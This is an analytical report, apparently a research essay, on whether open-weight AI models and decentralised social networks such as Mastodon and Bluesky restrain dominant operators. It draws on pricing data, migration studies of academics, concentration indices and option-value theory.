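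*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers more releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. The yield on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point in the weeks around a closed release and rose by about as much around an open one. Investors may expect the two kinds of AI to spread through the economy differently, or to benefit different people. Companies might also borrow more to build their own systems when a good open model appears. The sample is small, the rise around open releases is not always distinguishable from the general trend, and release dates could coincide with other news. The results suggest that investors see an economic difference between open and closed releases, but they do not show whether operators improve their terms.

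### Where the profits went

Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from one part of the AI industry to another without eliminating them. People who pay for AI are mostly buying a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also want software that connects the model to their files and tools, up-to-date information, enough computing power to answer promptly, and somebody to hold responsible if it fails, which a hospital doesn't get by downloading the weights.

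Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. An alternative that cannot take on new customers puts little pressure on incumbents. Publishing the model's weights can ease the shortage by letting other companies run K3 on their own machines, which Krywko suggests is a practical reason for Moonshot to give them away. But the licence limits how much others can help. According to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026), small and medium-sized organisations may run K3 themselves, while large cloud companies face restrictions on selling access to it.

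Taboga cites open-source software as a precedent. In the 1990s many software companies expected free programs to wipe out their profits, but those that controlled distribution or the customer relationship found ways to make money from them. Microsoft now sells access to Linux on its cloud service, and Oracle acquired the company behind MySQL, a free competitor to its own database. AI companies have begun to do the same. OpenAI has published a family of open-weight models called GPT-OSS, and Google and Nvidia have their own. This is a real change in the terms OpenAI offers, since it had kept the weights of its main models secret from GPT-3 onwards. With these releases, some of the alternatives now come from the operators they are supposed to restrain.

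Usage figures are consistent with redistribution. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Taboga's estimates of its weekly token traffic show that use of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew enormously while those models lost most of their share.

| Week beginning | Closed models from the four US companies | Everything else | The four companies' share |
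|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the year after R1's release, the four companies' share hardly changed. It then fell sharply in six months, although their own traffic nearly tripled. A company in this position has mostly missed out on new customers rather than lost existing ones, so it may feel less pressure than a 41-point fall in share suggests. Nvidia's quarterly revenue also grew, from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026, as lower model prices encouraged people to use more AI.

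OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing a line of code. Large companies often buy directly from a developer and build their systems around its tools, so they are probably more loyal. But that loyalty has limits. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Do customers care about price?

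An operator has little reason to match the prices of cheaper models if customers barely respond to price. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025 and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage. But price explained very little of the difference in usage between models. A model that was 10% cheaper than another was used only about 0.5–0.7% more. At that rate, halving a price would raise usage by about 4%, and the developer would lose almost half its revenue.

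These figures do not show what would happen if a company cut the price of a particular model. Expensive models tend to be better, and people use them for their quality, which hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly $2 per million tokens and was among the most popular models on the site, whereas a small, old Qwen model at five cents had few users. If Anthropic had halved Claude's price, its traffic might have grown by much more than 4%. Björkegren cites other research finding that the shares of open and closed models on an AI marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities, as they would if the two competed.

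The averages also hide big differences between uses. More than half of the traffic to open-weight models was for role-play and storytelling, where mistakes matter little. Programmers and companies with difficult technical problems often paid more for a closed model. As open models improve, they can do more of this work, and Aubakirova and colleagues expect customers to become more sensitive to price. Their data leave out models people run on their own computers, as well as most large corporate contracts. Several of the researchers work for OpenRouter, and the others work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

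### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in summer 2026 suggests that it thought price mattered. On 30 July, two weeks after K3's launch, it cut the prices of its smaller models. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) describes competition with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers who were growing wary of the cost of AI. *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the range, by 80%. It cut the mid-range Terra by 20%, to $2 for input and $12 for output, just below K3. It left the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged and raised the price of a faster version. On 21 August it also cut Sol's price by more than 20%, according to 新京报's *部分美国人工智能公司下调大模型使用价格* (2026).

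By October the price gap between OpenAI's and Moonshot's flagship lines had closed. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot's new model cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

| Product line | July 2026 (input / output) | October 2026 (input / output) | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
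| Moonshot's Kimi | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 | 33% |

Price per token can be a poor measure of cost, because a new model may use more or fewer tokens for the same job. But each October model was newer than the one it replaced, so customers paid less per token for a more capable product.

Costs have been falling across the industry, and companies would have cut some prices without competition from open models. But cost savings alone would normally lower prices gradually and across the whole range. The July cuts were sudden and uneven, with the deepest reduction at the cheap end, where Chinese open-weight models were strongest, and none at first on the flagship. This resembles the airlines cutting fares at Midway and not at O'Hare. Serving Luna is also unlikely to have become 80% cheaper overnight. More plausibly, OpenAI's costs had been falling for some time and it passed the savings on when it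 had to. If so, competition determined when prices fell, within the limits set by computing costs.

Open-weight models were only part of that competition. Before K3 appeared, Chang reported a coming price war and cited the success of Claude, a closed model, alongside low-cost Chinese alternatives. OpenAI's customers had also been complaining about their bills. *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'* (최, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others cut prices to hold back Chinese models. That supports Chinese competition as a motive, but a Chinese company could sell a cheap model without publishing its weights.

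Open weights protect customers in a way that an ordinary cheap competitor cannot. When anyone may run a model, its price cannot stay far above the cost of renting the chips, because another host would undercut it. Even if DeepSeek had raised its price for R1, customers could have bought the same model elsewhere. K3's licence weakens this protection by restricting large cloud companies.

A test like the airline one would compare, over the same weeks, closed models that suddenly faced an open competitor of similar quality with closed models that did not. The summer of 2026 comes close, but too much happened at once, and OpenAI's flagship went only three weeks without a price cut. There is good evidence that competition lowered prices and suggestive evidence that open weights contributed.

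Low prices may not last, either. Xinhua reports an industry view that OpenAI was using its size to put pressure on competitors that rent their computing power and do not yet cover their costs. If some of them give up, OpenAI could raise its prices again. Xu and colleagues' model of AI developers also includes a strategy of charging little at first to keep customers later. Published weights would offer some protection, because models already released would remain available even if their developers shut down.

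Companies can also respond by improving their products. Days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than K3 on a widely used index of AI ability. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold finished models in reserve to answer rival releases, but Taboga found no public evidence for this. Anthropic may simply have been ready to release Opus 5.

### How far behind the open models are

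An open-weight model restrains an operator only if customers consider it good enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones, using the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

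| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap has no clear trend in this list, but open models were further behind in 2023. In an August 2026 retrospective, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a combined score of 39.9 to Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model from July 2023, and 75.7 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

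Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October Epoch AI put the delay at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the leading open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a delay of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

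The estimates differ partly because they cover different models, dates and skills, and a developer's models may do better on popular tests than on unfamiliar work. They all compare open models with publicly available closed ones, so they exclude any models the leading companies have built but not released.

How much a three-month delay matters depends on the task. Last summer's best model is probably as good as today's for sorting customer emails, but three months might matter a lot for finding flaws in software before an attacker does. If AI progress speeds up, the same delay will mean a wider gap in ability. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly argues that customers can do a task far more cheaply once an open model can do it, but that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Open models therefore limit what an operator can charge for older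 abilities much more than what it can charge for its newest ones.

### Who controls an open-weight model

The supply of new open-weight models depends on a few companies. In the timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), all four entries from February to August 2026 come from two companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. Use is also concentrated, though less than it was. Among the ten developers whose open models handled the most OpenRouter traffic in the year to November 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 59% of the tokens. By the end of that period, no single model had more than a quarter of open-weight use.

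A developer can stop publishing its weights at any time. OpenAI released its first language model openly in 2018, published its second in stages, and then kept the weights of its main models secret. If Moonshot did the same, K3.1 Pro would keep working but fall behind the closed models. The delay was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days a month later. If no better open model appeared for a year after its release, and the closed models kept improving, the delay would be about 14 months. Users of an old model would have enough time to make other arrangements, but their threat to leave the operator would weaken each month.

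Companies publish weights because it suits their business, and their reasons can change. Moonshot, for example, gains users whom it could not serve with its own chips. Chinese developers also benefit from public investment funds, state-backed computing centres and vouchers that reduce computing costs, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a low price comes from subsidy and how much from good engineering. The long survival of these models beside richer competitors is therefore weak evidence that voluntary alternatives can support themselves financially. Governments may also restrict foreign models, which would hurt American and European users most, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

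Some of these models may depend on the operators they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can use such exchanges for *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such exchanges. If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, closed developers could slow it by guarding access more carefully, and open models could never overtake closed ones by this method alone.

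Taboga gives a reason to think copying has limits. If an imitator has a small chance ε at each step of departing from what the original would do, its chance of departing at least once over *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 9.5% over 100 steps but 63% over 1,000. A model trained only on another's successful answers has little training in recovering from its own mistakes, so it may do well in short tests and badly on long tasks. Moonshot's K3 did well on long office tasks, which suggests that the company did much more than copy.

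Running the models takes specialised hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A 120-billion-parameter model that runs on a powerful home computer would need about 60 gigabytes. Most people who use K3 therefore have to rent it from a host with a data centre full of AI chips, which come mainly from Nvidia. Being able to choose among hosts is better than depending on one, but a chip shortage would affect them all. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best closed models within a year. People who want to run a model on their own hardware must usually accept that longer delay.

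Training is harder still to decentralise. Developers normally train a large model in one place or a few closely linked ones, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the public internet is too slow for that. Some groups reduce this traffic by letting each site train on its own for many steps and then share compressed updates. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at sites on three continents, using a trillion tokens of text. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and was then the largest model anyone had trained from scratch over the internet.

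A training run takes about six calculations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's does, only those parameters count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate calculations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 times |
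| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3, the base for R1 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 times |

Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the computing that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, and the leading companies have moved well beyond that since. The gap to DeepSeek V3 is much smaller, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a useful model but doesn't need the best one. The computing used for training over the internet grew about eightfold between the two projects in the table, but it would have to keep growing faster than the frontier for years to catch up. Until then, people who want an open-weight model near the frontier will depend on a company with a very large computing budget choosing to publish one.

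## Decentralised social networks in use

A few volunteers can run a small social network server, whereas training a leading AI model takes an enormous budget. Social networks are therefore a good test of whether people will use a decentralised alternative that is cheap and already works, and whether it stays decentralised once they join.

### How Mastodon and Bluesky work

Mastodon's servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, an open standard. Suppose Ana has an account on a server for historians, and Ben follows her from a server for engineers. When Ana posts, her server sends a copy to Ben's server, which shows it to him. Ben's server mostly receives posts from accounts that somebody on it follows, so a search there covers only part of the network. As *Labour pains* explains, each server mostly does its own moderation, and no central body enforces rules for everyone. *The Activist's Guide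 to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) calls this kind of network decentralised as a whole but centralised at each server.

Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, which divides the work of a Mastodon server among separate services. A *host* stores a user's posts, likes and list of follows. A *relay* collects updates from all the hosts and passes them on as a single stream. Apps, including Bluesky's own, build feeds from that stream, and moderation services label posts, which apps may then hide. A directory records which host holds each account. A user could keep their data with one organisation, read posts in another's app and rely on a third for moderation.

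Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped write the ActivityPub standard, questioned Bluesky's claim to be decentralised in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?*. In Willison's (2024) summary of her argument, a Mastodon server imports only the messages its users need, while a full participant in Bluesky's system has to keep a copy of the whole network. By November 2024, that copy exceeded 5 terabytes. It lets Bluesky's users search everything, but few groups will want to pay for the storage.

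### Who can cut a user off

| Layer | Who could cut Ana off | What she could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Her Mastodon server | The administrator | Her followers, if she moves in time, but not her old posts |
| Other Mastodon servers | Each administrator, by blocking her or her whole server | Her account and her readers elsewhere |
| Her Bluesky host | The host's operator | Her identity, posts and followers, if the host cooperates or she has a backup and a recovery key |
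| Relay | The relay's operator, by ignoring her host | Everything, but only apps that use another relay will show new posts |
| App or moderation service | The company or group running it | Everything, and other apps can still show her posts |
| Identity directory | The Bluesky company, by refusing to record a change | Her current account, but she might be unable to move it |

Zia, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fediverse Migrations* that a Mastodon user has to use their old account to start a move to a new one. If the administrator has already deleted the old account, or the server has vanished, the user has to rebuild their following from nothing.

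Bluesky accounts are easier to move because a user's identity doesn't belong to the host. According to Europe Atmosphere's *Your social media, at home in Europe*, users can change both app and host and keep their posts and followers. Only the end of the handle changes. However, the moving tool from Blacksky, an independent host, requires a code that the old host sends by email, and a hostile host could refuse to send it.

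Ana could still leave if she had saved a copy of her data and a recovery key, which would let her update the directory herself. *Bluesky Report* describes a service that makes hourly backups and can create such a key. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), about an astronomy network built on the protocol, argues that if the company became an adversary, users could move to new hosts and continue on a copy of the app. Moving this way is most realistic for people who prepared beforehand, and most users have probably never heard of a recovery key.

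Bluesky also runs the directory, as *A Blue Start* (2025) notes. It can't simply rewrite an entry, because every valid change needs a signature from the account's keys (*From Conversations to Commitments*, 2026). But for most people the host holds those keys, and the host is usually Bluesky. In 2025 the company announced that it would transfer the directory to an independent Swiss association.

*From Conversations to Commitments* identifies the relay's choice of hosts as the AT Protocol's main control point. A relay's operator can drop a host by changing a setting, and everyone on that host disappears from the apps that depend on the relay. Other groups can run their own relays, as Blacksky does. The protocol therefore allows a network that no single party can switch off, although the network people use today still depends heavily on one company.

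### Academics who opened Bluesky accounts

In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) followed 276,431 scholars with Twitter accounts. They compared the scholars' profiles with 16.7 million Bluesky accounts and found that 18% had joined Bluesky by December 2024. Among scholars who had used X at all since the start of that year, the figure was 27%. It ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities.

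Scholars with many followers and posts on Twitter were more likely to join Bluesky than those with few. They could join without giving up their Twitter audience, so having a large one was not necessarily a reason to stay away.

Scholars tended to join decentralised networks soon after their contacts did. Contacts may have influenced one another, or they may have reacted separately to the same news because people tend to connect with others like themselves (*homophily*). This makes influence hard to measure. If two climate scientists who follow each other join in the same week, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have been angry about the same change at X.

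Quelle and colleagues used a court order in Brazil to separate the influence of contacts from shared preferences. On 30 August 2024, the order abruptly suspended X throughout the country, giving Brazilians a reason to try Bluesky that was unrelated to the preferences of scholars elsewhere. If scholars abroad who followed many Brazilians then joined Bluesky more often than those who followed none, their Brazilian contacts had probably influenced them.

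About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian scholars opened Bluesky accounts within 30 days, compared with 0.37% of the whole sample. Scholars outside Brazil who followed at least four Brazilians became more than 7% more likely to join than those who followed none. Two-thirds of the increase came in the first week. Before the ban, the groups had been joining at similar rates. The results for scholars with Brazilian *followers* are less reliable because those groups were already diverging slightly before the ban.

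One weakness is that a chemist in Lisbon who follows four Brazilians probably also reads more Brazilian news, so she might have joined because she read about the ban, even if none of her contacts had moved. The similar rates before the ban don't rule this out, because there was no ban to read about then.

Even after the ban made X unavailable, about 93% of the Brazilian scholars did not open a Bluesky account in the following month. Some already had one, and others may have rarely used X, joined a different network or waited for the ban to end.

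### Simple contagion

The researchers also compared scholars across the whole period, pairing each one whose contact had just joined Bluesky with a similar scholar whose contacts had not. A contact's move more than doubled a scholar's chance of joining the next day, but the effect faded within a week. Without this matching, they would have overstated the influence of contacts, because homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, explained 62% of the apparent effect when one contact had moved in the past week and up to 93% when three or more had.

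In *simple contagion*, each contact who joins gives a person a separate chance of following, as each infected person might pass on a disease. If each chance is 2%, someone with five contacts who join has a 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, chance of joining too. In *complex contagion*, a person needs encouragement from several contacts, so a single contact joining has little effect, but the fifth might persuade them to join. Researchers usually expect complex contagion when a change requires sacrifice, and leaving a social network seems to.

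Quelle and colleagues simulated migrations that mixed these processes, then trained a program to recognise which process best explained each real scholar's move. It attributed 63.6% of moves to simple contagion, 31.8% to outside shocks such as the US election, and 3.6% to complex contagion. The accuracy of these shares depends on how well the simulations resemble real life, though a separate statistical test also supported simple contagion.

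The proposed explanation is that scholars can add a Bluesky account with almost no effort while staying on X, so seeing one colleague join may be enough to make them try it. If they had to give up X, they would wait until enough colleagues had moved.

### Insurance or departure

Most of the scholars who joined Bluesky did not leave X:

| By early 2025 | Joined Bluesky | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
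| Had deleted their X account | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| Were inactive on X | 17.9% | 31.4% |

At least 63% of those who joined Bluesky were still active on X. Quelle and colleagues therefore see a Bluesky account as insurance. Heavy users have the most to lose if X's owner changes the rules, so they set up a second account where they can rebuild their audience if necessary.

This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the motive from behaviour without asking anyone. People who were curious, or who hoped to leave X eventually, would have behaved the same way. Joiners were also less likely to be inactive on X, but this is weak evidence that they were protecting their position there, since they had been more active to begin with. The biggest wave of people joined in November 2024, so a count in early 2025 would miss those who took a year to leave.

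At least one organisation gives a reason close to insurance for moving its data. *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* describes how Waag Futurelab, a Dutch institute that still uses Bluesky, switched to a European host to gain more control over its presence on the network.

A second account does not free anyone from the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured, because everyone is still on X, but it may make leaving easier later. Scholars stayed on Bluesky 16% longer for every extra 10 percentage points of their available old contacts that they followed on the first day. This doesn't prove that finding contacts made them stay, because the keenest scholars may have both followed more contacts and stayed longer. But if it did, a group that has already reconnected could leave X together with much less disruption.

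### Academics who tried Mastodon

An earlier group of academics made a more deliberate attempt to leave Twitter. Wang and colleagues tracked scholars who had joined public lists of academics on Mastodon by the start of November 2022, just after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The number of them who posted on Mastodon fell 68%, from 7,505 that month to 2,398 in October 2023.

The researchers found Twitter accounts for 3,131 of these scholars, and 79.7% were still using them after November 2023. About 40% of the 3,131 had stayed on Mastodon for a long time while remaining active on Twitter. Only 7.4% had settled on Mastodon and either locked or stopped using their Twitter accounts. The sample leaves out people whose Twitter accounts had already disappeared, so it probably understates how many left for good.

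*Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 19,919 people who had advertised a Mastodon account on their Twitter profiles. Everyone in the sample had kept a Twitter account until at least November 2022, so the study can't measure how common it was to leave Twitter completely. Among the 15,336 who joined Mastodon after the takeover, the average number of links to others in the group was 15.2 on Twitter and 9.2 on Mastodon. An algorithm that looks for clusters of connected people found 278 on Twitter and 1,141 on Mastodon. Communities had broken into smaller pieces, although the Mastodon counts date from soon after the move, when many people were still looking for their contacts.

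The two main studies of academics on Bluesky and Mastodon measured different things, which may explain why academics seem to have taken to Bluesky and rejected Mastodon. Quelle and colleagues counted academics who opened a Bluesky account, while Wang and colleagues counted those still posting on Mastodon a year later. Every scholar in the Mastodon study had opened an account, so all of them would count as adopters by the first measure.

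Bluesky has also lost many of its users. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) cites estimates that its mobile app had 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and 10.7 million in spring 2026. These estimates leave out people who use a browser or another app on the same network, but they suggest that the November 2024 surge in users faded much as Mastodon's had. Nobody has published how many of the 18% were still posting a year later.

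Some of the difference is probably real. Bluesky looked much more like Twitter, and newcomers could search the whole network for people they knew. On Mastodon they had to choose a server before they understood what servers were. The ability to keep both accounts can't explain the difference, because academics could do that with Mastodon too.

Wang and colleagues found that scholars on Mastodon servers devoted to a subject had a 16% lower risk of dropping out at any given time than those on general servers. Information security researchers mostly gathered on one such server, and 40.9% of them stayed for nearly the whole year, a higher share than in other fields of similar size. Scholars who interacted with many different servers in their first month also stayed longer. Other small networks may therefore keep more members when an existing community moves together to its own space and keeps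 talking to outsiders than when people join individually. However, the security researchers were also unusually comfortable with new software, which may partly explain why they stayed.

### Changing servers

Mastodon, which has about 740,000 active users on more than 8,000 servers, lets researchers study what happens when people can leave a provider without leaving the network. Riederle (2026), in *Does Digital Platform Interoperability Deliver on Its Expectations?*, collected posts in which users explained why they were changing servers. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *How social media interoperability could restore user choice* (2026), he reports that users left badly run servers and chose among different rules, moderation policies and legal jurisdictions. The posts contradict critics' prediction that a shared technical standard would make all the servers alike.

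Users who switched servers could also keep their followers, which removes most of the network disadvantage of leaving for a smaller one. A user on a small server can still talk to anyone she already follows, but she sees fewer posts by strangers and gets worse search results. Riederle found that people moved to larger servers because they felt they were missing out. He blames unfinished software more than any technical limit, since Mastodon has a tiny paid staff and depends mostly on volunteers. Users who switched also lost their handle, their old posts and their membership of a local community, and had to compare the rules and services of many servers before choosing one.

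Zia and colleagues found that 8,745 of 516,505 users (1.69%) had changed servers at least once, mostly moving from large general servers to smaller ones devoted to a topic. The two servers run by Mastodon's own developers lost the most, accounting for 36.9% of all departures, while 6.6% of switchers moved to mastodon.social, the larger of the two.

Both results can be right. Zia and colleagues counted moves between servers, and 63% of these happened in November and December 2022, when newcomers who had signed up at the best-known server were finding more suitable ones. Riederle studied people's reasons for moving, but his evidence does not show how common each reason was. People who announce why they are leaving may also have stronger opinions than those who leave quietly.

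Zia and colleagues suggest that people switch servers to gain followers, because the median switcher had one follower on the old server and 72 more on the new one. But a move transfers followers away from the old account, so if the researchers counted them afterwards, as they seem to have done, the old account would have almost none left, however many it had before.

Because so few people switch, each server's size depends mostly on where newcomers sign up. Sending them to one large server by default could concentrate the network, even if most of those who later move choose a smaller one. This fits Allcott and colleagues' finding that many people never reconsider their search engine. However, the right to switch can still help users who stay, because an administrator who knows they could leave with their followers may treat them better.

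### Measuring recentralisation

The simplest measure of recentralisation is the largest provider's share of users. A more complete one is the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which economists use to judge competition. It is the sum of the squares of every provider's percentage share, so it is 10,000 when one provider has all the users and close to zero when they are spread across many tiny providers. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? applies the index to social networks and notes that economists usually call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 2,500.

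On 26 October 2026, the Bluesky company's own servers hosted 98.48% of Bluesky accounts, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*. The other 366,925 accounts were spread over about 1,800 servers. The company's share alone gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman concentration index of 98.48², or about 9,700 out of a maximum of 10,000.

Mastodon is far less concentrated. In Wang and colleagues' study, mastodon.social held 21.3% of the academics. If no other server held more, their concentration index would be between about 450 and about 2,030. The low figure assumes that everyone else was spread across many tiny servers, and the high one that three other servers were just as large and a fifth server held the rest. The whole range is below the usual line for high concentration, but it covers only academics in 2022 and 2023, and other users may be more inclined to join the biggest server. In 2019,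 52% of all Mastodon users were on 10% of the servers, according to a measurement cited by Peña-Fernández and colleagues.

Are We Decentralized Yet? also uses the *Shannon index*, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all servers, where *p* is each server's share of users. It is more sensitive to growth among small servers, so it would show early decentralisation that the other index misses. Bluesky scores below 0.2, while the maximum for 1,800 servers, reached when all have equal shares of users, is 7.5.

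The result also depends on what counts as an account. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* (2026) lists 115.2 million identities in Bluesky's directory, compared with 47.2 million registered users. About 43.5 million of the identities sit on hosts that Sifa groups as "Other / Junk", mostly from mass spam registrations. Counting these as users would lower the company's share to 61.4% and make Bluesky look much more decentralised than it is.

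Even genuine accounts may be dormant. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) estimates from a random sample that 85% of accounts had been inactive for at least 90 days. The independent hosts vary a lot:

| Independent host | Accounts | Active on 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgy Fed | 97,090 | 8.3% |
| W | 53,175 | 1.6% |
| Blacksky | 42,637 | 5.7% |
| Eurosky | 40,302 | 24.1% |
| Northsky | 1,839 | 72.2% |

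The largest of them, Bridgy Fed, is a bridge that copies accounts from Mastodon and similar networks, so many of its users have never chosen a Bluesky host. The seven independent hosts that bskycheck lists had about 22,400 active accounts in total that day, just under 2% of the roughly 1.27 million active across the network on a typical day. Their share of active accounts is therefore roughly the same as their share of all accounts.

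None of these figures measures how easily users could leave. An operator with 98% of accounts has less power if users can move within minutes and keep everything than if they must abandon their followers. By that standard, Bluesky does better than its index suggests, at least for users who prepare. But moving to Eurosky changes only the host. If a user still opens Bluesky's app, which relies on the company's relay and default moderation, the company can still hide her posts. Counting relays would add little, because even twenty independent relays make little difference if the most popular app reads from only one.

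Ethereum has a similar problem with hidden layers. People *stake* its currency, ether, by locking it up in return for a role in confirming transactions. In 2024 a service called Lido handled 31.7% of all staked ether, and the Coinbase exchange handled about 14%. A party that controlled more than a third could prevent transactions from becoming final, and Lido was close to that threshold. But Lido divides its stake among many separate operators, so its share is less dangerous than it looks.

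The figures for staking also don't measure how many users depend on the same software. A computer on the Ethereum network runs two programs, one to agree on the ledger with other computers and one to process transactions. In 2024 the two most popular programs of the first kind together had nearly 70% of users, and the top two of the second kind had 82%. A single programming error could therefore affect thousands of independent owners.

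### Did any of this change X?

The number of academics who left X because of Bluesky was probably small. In Quelle and colleagues' data, those who joined Bluesky were 7.1 percentage points more likely to have deleted their X accounts than those who didn't. Since only 18% joined, that is about 1.3% of all the scholars. The true effect could be larger, because joiners were heavier users who might otherwise have been especially unlikely to delete their accounts. But 1.3% is far below the 38% and 73% thresholds at which the operator in the earlier examples would offer everyone better terms.

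X could lose revenue without losing accounts if people spent less time there. Multi-homing, or using several networks at once, makes this loss gradual and hard for outsiders to see. It also gives X less reason to act than a mass departure would, because the people it might win back still see its advertisements.

If X did improve its service, it might be responding to Threads, which belongs to another large operator, Meta, rather than to Bluesky. The Desk reports estimates from summer 2026 of about 147 million daily users for Threads and about 3 million for Bluesky's mobile app.

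A good test would copy the airline studies and compare groups of X users who differed in how easily they could leave. Academics in the arts joined Bluesky more than twice as often as those in medicine, and Brazilians had a sudden reason to join in August 2024. But X sets most of its rules for everyone at once, so it may treat the groups alike. Researchers would have to look at things X can vary between users, such as how many advertisements they see, how widely their posts spread and how quickly moderators answer their complaints. They would also need records from before the change, which are hard to collect because X restricts outside access.

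Brazil is a poor test of how X responds to users leaving for Bluesky. X returned there in October 2024 after complying with the court's demands, so any change in its conduct might reflect legal pressure instead. Internal documents would be more useful, particularly if they showed managers discussing departures to Bluesky or Mastodon before changing a policy.

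## Resilience and option value

A scholar with a Bluesky account has somewhere to go if X gets much worse or stops working, even if Bluesky never makes X treat its users better. Economists can estimate what having this option is worth, and engineers can estimate how often a backup will fail at the same time as the main system.

### What a spare choice is worth

The economic theory of option value began with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, writing separately in the same year. They studied how much wild land to develop when nobody knows how highly people will value it later. An owner who leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, because the owner can learn more before deciding. An OECD guide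 to cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for option value: the future is uncertain, a decision is irreversible, and people can gather new information in the meantime.

Shutting down an alternative that is hard to revive removes an option users may need later. Suppose a dominant system is worth 100 to its users if it stays good, which is 80% likely, and 20 if it turns bad. The alternative is worth 70. Without the alternative, the expected value to users is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. With it, they can switch if the main system turns bad, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. Keeping the alternative is therefore worthwhile if upkeep costs less than 10, even if nobody uses it while the main system is good.

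| Situation | Calculation | What the alternative adds |
|---|---|---|
| Users keep it in working order | 0.2 × (70 − 20) | 10 |
| Switching to it costs 10 | 0.2 × (70 − 10 − 20) | 8 |
| Users could rebuild it later for 30 | 0.2 × 30 | 6 |
| Users neglect it, and it works only half the time | 0.2 × 0.5 × (70 − 20) | 5 |
| Users must choose for good before they learn anything | – | 0 |

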